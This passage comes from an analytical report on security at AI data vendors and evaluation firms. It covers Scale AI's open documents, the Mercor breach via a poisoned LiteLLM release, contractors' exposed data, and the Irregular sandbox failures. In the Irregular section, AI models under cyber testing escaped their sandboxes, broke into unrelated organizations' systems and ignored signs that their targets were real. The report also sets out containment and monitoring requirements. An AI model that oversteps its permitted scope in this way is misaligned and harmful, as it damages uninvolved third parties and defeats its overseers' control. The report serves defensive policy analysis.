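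Meta's own files were exposed, and it had just bought almost half of Scale AI. Ownership gives a customer a reason to care about the vendor's losses, but not about the losses of rival labs. In the worked example with five labs, separation saves the vendor $2 million a year and each lab $1.6 million. A lab that bought the whole vendor would save $3.6 million from separation at a cost of $6 million, so it would still choose the shared system.

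Controlled access to documents is a different case because it costs much less. At $1.7 million a year, it would have paid for itself by removing a 5% yearly chance of losing $34 million. Google alone planned to spend about $200 million. Scale's margin on that work isn't public, but at the gross margin of about one-third reported for Mercor, losing Google would cost Scale about $67 million a year. If Scale had seen even a 3% yearly chance of losing Google over the open documents, restricting them would have been in its own financial interest.

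The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that vendors accept too much risk because others bear the losses. Scale may have judged that customers would never leave over publicly readable documents, in which case the incentive problem is real. More likely, Scale kept using open links out of habit from when it was smaller, and nobody assessed the total risk. Contractors told Business Insider that they had to verify their identity, sometimes on camera, to use Scale's work platform, yet people could open the project documents without identifying themselves. If Scale had deliberately weighed the risks, it would probably have been more consistent.

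### How much worker data the vendor collects

Those identity checks are now part of a separate dispute. On October 27, 2026, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, though each complaint concerns an individual worker. According to Rijo, noyb alleges that advertising and analytics trackers followed people while they worked, that workers had to repeat biometric identity checks, and that Scale ignored workers' requests for their own data.

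The French complaint alleges that one tracking tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

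Outlier's published policies show how a vendor's choices can increase the damage from a future breach. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and may keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. Suppose a platform has 100,000 active contractors and replaces half of them each year. If it keeps everyone's records for the full two years, an intruder could find records on 200,000 people, half of whom no longer work there. If it deleted the records after three months, the total would be 112,500. Earlier deletion would protect most of the former workers, though it wouldn't make an intrusion less likely. Contractors who have sued Mercor over its 2026 breach complain about the loss of similar records.

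On projects that use screen monitoring, Scale's tool can take an image about once a minute, which may show other browser tabs, notifications or information about third parties. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that it can keep screen video for 90 days. If 10,000 contractors each worked 20 monitored hours a week, Scale would hold about 12 million images at any time. If it chose to keep them for 90 days, it would hold about 154 million.

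Contractors who refuse this monitoring can't do paid work on the projects that require it. The labs have some reason to want it, because it helps Scale catch contractors who cheat or copy confidential instructions. But the images may also show the labs' tasks and grading rules, which would give an intruder another copy to steal.

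## The Mercor breach of 2026

In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, whose customers then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and an extortion group offered the stolen data for sale. Scale AI's files, by contrast, were open to anyone with a link, but nobody is known to have taken them. The Mercor breach is closer to the worked example than the Scale case because one intrusion put several competing labs' work at risk. But outsiders don't know how Mercor kept the labs' work apart, so the breach is better evidence on who paid for it than on whether a different design would have limited it.

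### From a software library to Mercor

The attack exploited LiteLLM, a third-party open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers download it nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. A group called TeamPCP first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of building and releasing the library ran in one environment. The scanner could therefore read the passwords for publishing new versions, and TeamPCP used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

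LiteLLM's build system was a small shared architecture, and Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that sharing increased the damage one compromised component could do. They now run testing, scanning and publishing in isolated environments. The new system produced its first release on March 30, six days after the attack, which suggests that separation had been practical all along. LiteLLM's security certificates, obtained through the compliance firm Delve, did not prevent the attack. Many of the losses fell on LiteLLM's users, who had no say in how its developers released the software.

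The malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on March 24, although The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), ComplianceHub and one of the first lawsuits against Mercor all give the date as March 27. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first malicious version at 10:39 UTC on March 24. Schaumann (2026) sent a warning titled *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* to a public mailing list on March 25, which rules out the later date. The mistake may have come from LiteLLM's notice, which gives March 27 as the day of its last update.

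The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public site that distributes Python software, blocked them. They searched any machine that installed them for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, and sent what they found to the attackers. Companies that had set their systems to install only a specific, older version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official packaged edition, which was set up the same way. That precaution costs very little, although it delays security fixes.

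On March 30 Lapsus$, an older extortion group, claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed a breach the next day, describing itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first victim of TeamPCP's campaign to officially confirm a breach. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the breach and that outside forensic experts were investigating.

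If the attackers got in on March 24 and finished by March 30, they could have taken four terabytes by copying about 60 megabits a second. A good home internet connection can do that, so the claimed size is feasible. On those dates, Mercor would also have had several days to notice the copying or cancel the stolen keys. Schaumann's message had already warned that the malicious version stole credentials, but it is not known when Mercor canceled its keys.

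### What is confirmed and what isn't

Mercor has confirmed the breach, but much of what people repeat about it comes from the attackers or from lawyers suing the company.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Malicious versions of the library appeared on March 24 | Confirmed by LiteLLM |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Lapsus$ held some real Mercor data | Likely, since it published samples |
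| The data came to four terabytes | Claimed by Lapsus$ |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Which labs' material leaked, and how much | Unknown, apart from one press description |
| How the attackers got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files | Unknown in detail |
| How Mercor separated its customers' work | Unknown |

The four terabytes supposedly consist of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These figures add up to roughly four terabytes, but they all come from the people selling the data. The Record reported that Lapsus$ claimed a smaller amount, hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself found four terabytes exposed, but Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. The published samples appeared to include Slack messages,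 internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the group had real data, but they don't establish how much.

Interviews and identity documents make up nearly three-quarters of the claimed haul by size. Size is a poor guide to what the labs lost, though, because written instructions take up little space. Ten thousand project documents of one megabyte each would total ten gigabytes, about 0.25% of the haul.

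### Would separated systems have limited the loss?

Little is public about Mercor's architecture. Its help pages mention Slack, Airtable and Notion as project tools, according to TechInformed, and another page mentions Okta, a login management service. A vendor can give each lab its own workspace in such tools or put every lab in the same one, and the tool names don't show which Mercor did.

The best evidence for a shared system is the description of the stolen material in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026), which lists internal records showing how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its systems for reinforcement learning. If that description is right, one intrusion reached at least two labs' secrets. But the records could have come from Mercor's own chat, where staff may have discussed both labs even if the company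 kept their project files separate. Lazarus doesn't explain who identified the records.

Whether separate systems for each lab would have limited the damage depends on where LiteLLM was running. If it ran on one machine that held the keys to every customer's files, separation would have helped considerably, because a machine that served only one lab would have held only that lab's keys.

Suppose Mercor had given five labs separate systems and used LiteLLM in all of them. The number of systems affected would have depended on how often each installed new software. If each did so once a day at a random time, any one system would have had about a 3% chance of installing the malicious update during the 40-minute window, and it is very unlikely that all five would have. If each did so every half hour, as a busy engineering team's automatic builds might, all five would have installed it. In the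 worked example, separation stops being worthwhile once more than 40% of intrusions exploit flaws common to every system, and a malicious update to a popular library can be such a flaw.

Contractors would have gained little from separation between labs if Mercor kept everyone's identity records in one store. They needed their passport scans and tax forms stored where project software couldn't open them, since a program that sends test questions to an AI model doesn't need those records.

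Mercor's remark about thousands of companies explains how the attackers got in, but not how much they could reach afterward. In one of the first lawsuits, Lisa Gill, a plaintiff from Hawaii, alleges that Mercor failed to require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt sensitive data, restrict access to personal information, watch for suspicious activity, or change passwords regularly, according to ComplianceHub. These allegations are unproven, and a second proof of identity often does nothing against stolen keys that programs use to log in. But restricting access would probably have reduced the loss, even within a single shared system.

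If Gill is right, carelessness explains the breach better than a calculation that others would bear the losses. Most of these precautions cost far less than running five separate systems, and they protect the vendor as well as its customers. The public evidence doesn't show whether Mercor used a shared architecture, or whether separation would have reduced the labs' losses.

### What the labs may have lost

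The labs worried mainly that competitors would learn how they train their models. Mercor's files may have revealed how labs select data, what labeling rules they give contractors, and which training strategies they use. A rival can commission its own training examples, but it would normally have to work out these methods through expensive trial and error.

Meta responded by pausing its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. The Next Web's summary mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but the article itself says that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure. Google was also reportedly assessing the breach. None of these companies has published an estimate of its losses, and they have good reason not to, since competitors would learn from one which of the stolen material was worth reading.

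According to a report, naming conventions leaked from Mercor helped outsiders reach an unreleased Anthropic model. This is plausible, because a program that sends requests to a model has to name it, and the attackers claimed to have Mercor's source code. But the published descriptions of the stolen data don't mention naming conventions, and Mercor hasn't confirmed that any leaked. Even with the model's name, the outsiders would have needed an account with permission to use it if Anthropic's systems were working properly. The leak could have helped them find the model without giving them access to it, so the report is weak evidence of how much the Mercor breach harmed Anthropic.

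In an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kannegieter gauges the value of the data by comparing its asking price with what Mercor paid contractors to produce such material. The sellers reportedly wanted $1 million for a copy, without promising exclusivity. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or $45 million a month. Kannegieter reasons that if the stolen data covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay alone could exceed the asking price many times over.

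The $1.5 million figure may be low. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and if it paid two-thirds of that to contractors, it paid them about $2.3 million a day.

This comparison measures what a buyer might save, not what the labs lost, since the labs still have their data. The low price may also reflect how hard stolen data is to sell. A buyer can't easily check it before paying, risks prosecution, and knows that Lapsus$ can sell the same files to a competitor. If the files were mostly interviews and passport scans, a lab looking for training data might not have thought them worth $1 million.

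### The proposal for federal security help

Kannegieter proposes that the US government help protect data vendors whose work matters to the national interest. It would share threat intelligence, test the vendors' defenses and help them respond to attacks. He notes that the National Security Agency already offers cybersecurity services to defense contractors, and that the FBI gives private companies vulnerability assessments and information on specific threats. He also argues that companies will invest less in expensive data if competitors can use stolen copies without paying.

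The government has information about foreign intelligence services that a vendor can't buy, and a company as young as Mercor is unlikely to have much experience resisting them. It's less clear that federal help would have prevented this breach. A public warning about LiteLLM was available within about a day, so Mercor may have had trouble acting on information rather than getting it. Government specialists might have helped it find and cancel the stolen keys faster.

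Free assistance would also change the vendor's choice of architecture. Suppose that in the worked example it halved the yearly chance of an intrusion, from 5% to 2.5%. The combined expected losses of the vendor and the labs under the shared system would fall from $12.5 million to $6.25 million a year. Separation would then save them $5 million a year instead of $10 million, which is less than the $6 million it costs, so the vendor would be right to keep the shared system.

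Excluding government spending, this would cost the group less than separation without federal help, which costs $8.5 million a year. But the labs would still expect to lose $5 million a year, compared with $2 million under separation alone. Taxpayers would be paying to reduce the risk of a design that the vendor chose because it was cheap. The government could make its help conditional on better architecture, but Kannegieter doesn't propose this. His proposal makes the most sense against foreign governments' hackers, whom even a careful vendor would struggle to keep out.

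### What the contractors lost

The usual figure of 40,000 affected people comes from Gill's complaint, which proposes a class of more than 40,000. The figure in another complaint, according to HR Dive, is only "more than 100", probably because federal law generally requires at least 100 members for a class action of this kind. Neither figure is a count of the people in the stolen files.

The user database, claimed to be 211 gigabytes, could hold records on far more than 40,000 people. With 40,000, it would hold about five megabytes on each person, enough for a résumé and several scanned pages. But it could also cover five million people, roughly the size of the network Mercor now advertises, with 42 kilobytes on each, enough for contact details and the text of a résumé. The three terabytes of video and identity documents fit the smaller number better, at about 75 megabytes a person.

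The records are unusually sensitive. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, published by one of the law firms suing the company, lists recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background checks, tax and banking information, and screenshots from Insightful, a program that monitored contractors' computers. These records could help a criminal impersonate someone by face and voice as well as by name and tax number. The plaintiffs say they have spent time dealing with the breach and face a higher risk of identity theft. They would struggle to prove that a later fraud used data taken from Mercor rather than from another breach.

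Some contractors had supplied the same information many times. NaTivia Esson, who worked through Mercor from March 2025 to March 2026, says she submitted a tax form each time she received new work. A vendor could probably ask for the form once and keep it in a separate payroll system, which would leave fewer copies for an intruder to find.

Screenshots can also expose people who never dealt with Mercor. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, who sued in Texas, allege that Insightful recorded medical data, privileged conversations with lawyers, and other companies' source code and trade secrets. They point out that Mercor's contracts prohibited contractors from disclosing their employers' confidential information, but its monitoring software could collect that information from their screens.

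According to ComplianceHub, contractors filed five class actions in California and Texas between April 1 and April 7. On April 21, Hausfeld and another firm filed one more, which also makes claims under the federal law on credit reports and background checks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a press report, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, that counted at least seven. It is unclear whether the courts have since combined these cases or whether Mercor has settled any.

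White and Beltran are also suing Delve and LiteLLM's company, as well as up to ten AI companies that they haven't yet named. They accuse the AI companies of training models on material that Mercor's monitoring collected. If a court accepts this theory, labs could owe money to people they never hired, which would give labs a stronger reason to ask how their vendors handle contractors' data. Gill wants damages and an order requiring Mercor to improve its security. Contractors have no say in how Mercor designs its systems, so a court order may be their only way to influence it.

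Meta's pause presumably also cost some contractors money, since their paid work on its projects had stopped. A customer that punishes a vendor by withdrawing business therefore also hurts the vendor's workers, including those whose data the attackers took.

### What Mercor lost

Mercor's clearest loss is Meta's business, and there is no good public evidence that Meta returned. In July, Lazarus reported that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed every frontier lab had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach. Foody also claimed as customers all of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large US technology companies that includes Meta, except Tesla. Yet 茄子 wrote two weeks later that Meta had not resumed work, and Meta is not among the top customers named in The Information's report on Mercor's investor documents. Foody may have been counting a customer whose contracts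 were on hold, or Meta may have kept buying something else. His funding announcement in November mentions neither Meta nor the breach.

The other customers more than made up for its absence. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Mercor had told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子, so it seems to have passed its forecast two months early. Handshake, a rival vendor, didn't quite double its AI-training revenue between January and the latest reported figure. Any customers who left Mercor because of the breach don't seem to have gone to Handshake in large numbers.

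Mercor also had to pay investigators and lawyers, and it hasn't published those costs. The lawsuits could add to them, but if payments to contractors were typical of data-breach settlements, they would be small relative to Mercor's revenue.

Meta's share of Mercor's revenue isn't public, so any estimate of the loss requires a guess. If Meta would have provided 10% of $2 billion in annual revenue, losing that business would cost Mercor about $66 million a year in gross profit, at its margin of about 33%. That is more than six times the $10 million that the vendor in the worked example loses for each exposed lab. It is an upper estimate because Mercor could offer the same experts to other labs while demand was growing.

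A vendor's choice of architecture depends on how much of this loss it could expect to avoid. In the worked example, separation reduces each lab's yearly chance of exposure from 5% to 1%. If Mercor had expected only Meta to leave after a breach, separation would have saved it 4% of $66 million, or about $2.6 million a year. If it had expected every exposed lab to leave, the saving would have been about $24 million a year, because foundation model makers provide about 91% of its revenue. Separating the systems of a company this large might well cost more than $2.6 million but less than $24 million.

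Meta is the only customer publicly known to have left, so Mercor's losses were probably too small to be strong evidence against the thesis that vendors have too little reason to separate their customers' work. Still, the losses weren't trivial, and Mercor couldn't have known in advance that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay. A cautious vendor might have separated its systems to avoid even a modest chance of losing all these customers. But other vendors have now seen a competitor suffer a very public breach and double its valuation within the year, which gives them less reason to worry about the next breach.

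Lazarus suggests that the labs stayed with Mercor because they were either remarkably loyal or had nowhere else to go at this scale. It is also possible that their own investigations found that little of value had leaked. In that case the labs' losses were small, and Mercor's choice of architecture, whatever it was, harmed them less than the headlines implied. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what was in the stolen files. The harm to contractors is the same under all three.

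## Architecture approval: Irregular's test environment and the rules that followed

In tests that the security firm Irregular ran for several AI labs, machines that should have been sealed off had a working internet connection. In 2026, AI models used it to break into companies that had nothing to do with the tests. A lab that insisted on a sealed design and checked that it got one would very probably have prevented this. Labs have since begun to put such demands in writing, which makes the case a good test of architecture approval. It is unclear whether a better design would have limited the Mercor breach.

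### A vendor that has to keep models in

Irregular is a Tel Aviv startup with about 45 employees, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Before releasing a model, labs hire Irregular to test how well the model could carry out a cyberattack. The usual method is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into an imaginary company's network and retrieve hidden information. The labs switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure everything it can do. That leaves the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the test runs, as the main protection for everyone outside it.

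Irregular's architecture has to contain the model, whereas a data vendor's has to keep out intruders, but the arrangements are otherwise similar. In both, the vendor builds the environment, and the lab receives a result that may look the same whether or not the environment was sealed.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Frenkel describes this as one of Irregular's tests, but the environment was OpenAI's own, and OpenAI (2026) says the two matters are separate. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which wasn't necessary in Irregular's tests because the connection was open.

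### What Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude reached the internet through Irregular's environment and broke into the systems of three organizations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false.

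The search missed some transcripts. While gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that their targets were real, Anthropic withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. But it still believes none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

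At least one of Irregular's tests therefore had an open connection in January, and Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July. Reading transcripts afterward is a poor way to catch such a fault. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a program that tried to contact an outside website before the test began could have found it in seconds, as long as it tried from every machine the model might control.

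Anthropic's discovery also helped its competitors. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The four labs had used the same vendor for months, and Anthropic looked because of an unrelated incident. This resembles the worked example with five labs, where each lab can hope that another will pay for an inspection.

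### The victims had no contract

The organizations that Claude broke into were not customers of Irregular and had never agreed to be tested. One shared its name with the fictional company in an exercise. Claude obtained login credentials there and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

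This weakens the assumption, used in the worked example, that labs suffer most of the loss from a bad design and so gain by paying for a better one. With test environments, a lab and its vendor could both be satisfied with a cheap, unsafe design. Suppose a secure sandbox costs $1 million a year more than an insecure one and prevents $5 million in expected harm to third parties, but reduces the lab's and vendor's own expected losses by only $500,000 in total. The lab would have no financial reason to demand the secure sandbox, even if it had the right to.

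After the incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and all four companies had to make embarrassing announcements. Legal consequences are less certain. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. For now, bad publicity seems to be a lab's main reason to care about harm to strangers.

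### Misunderstanding or setup error

Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". OpenAI called it a misconfiguration of the testing environment, and Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed its model onto the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called cutting off access a matter of "basic control measures".

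These descriptions call for different remedies. If there was a misunderstanding about what the environment was supposed to be, a written design that both sides had approved would have exposed it. If both sides wanted a sealed environment and somebody at Irregular made a setup error, approving the design on paper would not have caught it, because the lab would have approved a sealed environment and then used an open one.

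Irregular has given some support to both explanations. Its August retrospective, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes the internet access as unintentional, but also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". It argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a simpler mistake: nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, and the company corrected this the same day. Since Anthropic says neither side knew about the connection, a setup error seems the more likely cause. A vague agreement about the setup may have made the error harder to notice.

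The labs share the blame with the vendor. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access without checking. It concedes that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. But Irregular was selling expertise in this kind of work, so its customers had some reason to assume that it could isolate a test environment from the internet.

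Irregular's retrospective does little to restore that confidence. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized it in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* for giving no dates, naming no one responsible for the fixes, and offering no criteria for outsiders to verify them. The retrospective also doesn't say how many incidents there were. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular also writes that it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but the victims weren't customers.

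Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and created a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. By August 7 it had cut off internet access for every model it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. It also promised a white paper on safe testing but doesn't appear to have published it.

The case only weakly supports the idea that vendors choose risky designs because others bear the losses. Irregular says it closed the connection within a day, so the work involved can't have been the obstacle. Time pressure is a more plausible one. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations, and a vendor working that fast may skip a check, especially if a failure would mostly hurt others.

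### The practices Anthropic asked its partners to adopt

On August 31, Anthropic published a set of practices for outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, which apply in full to partners who run cyber tests on their own systems. In its September report, the company calls them requirements for partners.

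By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, which the test software uses to send requests to the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The setup must pass a check before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

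Before the evaluation begins, the partner has the model test the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, while people watch closely. It does this without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish the task, which is how at least two of the break-ins started.

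The written instructions to the model must list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because an order remains valid even if somebody has misconfigured the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" was a factual claim that turned out to be wrong.

During the run, an automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor is supposed to alert a person and end the exercise.

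This amounts to architecture approval, though it isn't called that. The customer sets minimum design requirements, the vendor has to accept them before it gets the work, and exceptions need a discussion with the customer. Most of the requirements are specific enough to check.

| Requirement | How a lab could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Try to reach an outside address from every machine in the sandbox | An unusual route that nobody tried |
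| Escape test | Read the record of the test or repeat it | A flaw that only a more capable model would find |
| Solvable exercise | Ask for a solution and run it | A target that goes offline later |
| Written scope | Read the instructions | Wording that a model interprets too generously |
| Live monitoring | Plant a harmless violation and see whether the run stops | A violation that looks like part of the exercise |

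Monitoring is the hardest item to get right. Irregular points out that the logs of an ordinary cyber test are full of attacks, because the model is supposed to attack. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of runs, staff would have to check about a hundred false alarms for every real incident. A sealed sandbox makes monitoring much easier, because any contact with an outside address is a violation, whatever the model is trying to do.

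A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much monitoring can help. The institute had deliberately given models internet access in an evaluation that started on July 25, and some of them went beyond the permitted targets. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the January incident in Irregular's environment went undiscovered for more than six months.

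Anthropic's published text doesn't specify who performs the check before each evaluation. It also doesn't mention a right to audit, a penalty for breaking the rules, or approval of a partner's later changes. The private contracts may cover some of this. But if partners check their own sandboxes, Anthropic is relying on the kind of firm that missed the open connection. A cheap improvement would be to have the testing software try the connections automatically, send the lab the results, and start only if every attempt failed.

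### What other labs and governments have done

OpenAI promised on August 4 to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors, which include time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Its conditions for effective reviews include sound security and a clear division of responsibility (杨, *OpenAI新举措*).

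A lab can also supply its own environment instead of approving a vendor's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and safeguards under rules that include a secure on-site environment. This gives the lab direct control over the architecture, but also over the conditions in which outsiders judge it. A lab's own environment is not always safer, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company has since tightened containment for its internal training and testing. Anthropic's August review of its internal tests found several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

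It is unclear whether Meta or Google has set comparable rules for outside testers. Meta told Frenkel that it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

Government bodies have settled on much the same measures as Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, is mainly for the senior leaders who authorize such tests. It warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises them to rehearse emergency shutdowns. The centre's earlier guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), recommends writing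 security requirements and the division of responsibility into supplier contracts.

### Approval as a contract term

Anthropic's practices cover one narrow kind of work. A lab that wanted similar control over a data vendor would need a more general clause, starting with a requirement that the vendor submit its design. For a company like Mercor, this could be a few pages stating where each customer's files and the contractors' identity records are stored, which people and programs can open them, which outside software those programs load, and which subcontractors receive copies. A vendor that has grown quickly may never have written this down, so doing so could be useful even before the lab reads it.

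The lab then compares the design with its minimum requirements, which work best if they describe a testable outcome. "No single credential may open two customers' files" is better than "the vendor shall follow industry standards", and it leaves the vendor free to choose how to comply. For contractors' records, a lab might require that no program used for project work can open the store of passport scans and tax forms.

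Sign-off should depend on a test of the finished system as well as on the design. For a separated architecture, the test could be to try opening one customer's files with a login from another customer's project. The vendor can run this test with dummy files so that no lab sees a competitor's work.

After sign-off, the vendor has to notify the lab before changing anything the requirements cover. This would include moving files to a new storage location, opening a route to the internet or bringing in a subcontractor. Requiring notice of every software update would be useless, because the lab would receive hundreds and stop reading them.

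The last part of the clause lets the lab stop work if the vendor breaks the terms. A lab can usually withhold new work anyway, as Meta did after the Mercor breach, but a contract can settle who pays during a stoppage. If the lab owes nothing, it may threaten to stop work to bargain over price, but if it owes the full fee, the vendor has little to fear. A reasonable compromise would make the vendor bear the cost if the violation proves real and the lab bear it otherwise. The contractors should get paid for finished work in either case.

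Approval also works on a vendor that is too poor to pay a penalty for a breach, because the customer won't send it any work until the design passes a test.

### Cost, delay, drift and responsibility

Vendors will charge more for a design that costs them more to run, which is fine when the design is worth the money. But suppose separation in the worked example cost $12 million a year, more than it saves. The labs would still want it if they could make the vendor pay, because it would reduce their own losses. A lab is less likely to demand wasteful precautions if it has to pay for them.

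Reviewing designs is cheap by comparison, at least for a lab. If two engineers each cost $1,500 a day and spend two weeks on a vendor, one review costs $30,000 and fifty cost $1.5 million. That is 0.15% of the $1 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments. The burden is heavier for a vendor with 45 employees and four large customers that each set their own rules. Some small testing firms might give up, and labs would lose some of the variety that makes outside tests valuable. A common set of requirements would reduce this problem.

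Delay is a more serious objection for testing firms. If a lab took one day to approve each evaluation, a job that now takes 48 to 72 hours would take between a third and a half longer. Labs under pressure to release a model would be tempted to waive the approval. The lab can avoid most of the delay by approving a standard environment once and having software check each copy before use. Only unusual requests, such as internet access for a realistic test, would then need a person's approval. Delay matters less for data vendors, because their projects often last weeks and many share the same storage.

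A test environment can also drift from the design the lab approved. Irregular notes that its environments may change over time, and that someone can register a real website whose name matches a fictional company in an old test. If a vendor makes ten configuration changes a week and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a route to the internet, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 41%. An annual review could leave that route open for months. The check before every evaluation is the most valuable of Anthropic's requirements because it would find the route before the next test.

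Approval may also shift responsibility onto the lab. After an incident, a vendor could argue that it had built what the lab approved, and it might take less care if it expected that argument to work. A lab might respond by refusing to look at designs so that nobody could hold it responsible for them. The contract can partly address this by stating that approval doesn't excuse the vendor's own mistakes. The vendor would be responsible for any difference between the approved design and the system it ran, and the lab for flaws in the requirements it imposed. Under that division, an open connection in a supposedly sealed sandbox would be Irregular's fault, and the false statement in the prompt would be Anthropic's.

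Shifting some responsibility to the labs might even be desirable. A lab knows more than its vendor about what an unreleased model can do, and it decides which safeguards to switch off. It also has far more money than a startup like Irregular. If approving the design made a lab partly liable to the companies its models broke into, the lab would have a reason to consider those companies' losses when deciding how strict to be about the design.

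## The Fireworks AI breaches of 2026: when customers design part of the system

Architecture approval rests on the assumption that a customer will choose a safer design than the vendor would. The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts AI models for other companies, cast some doubt on this. Two of its customers, Uber and the coding company Cursor, had built the storage that attackers read. A third, the workspace software company Notion, had a contract that barred Fireworks from keeping its data, but Fireworks kept it.

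### Two intrusions in October

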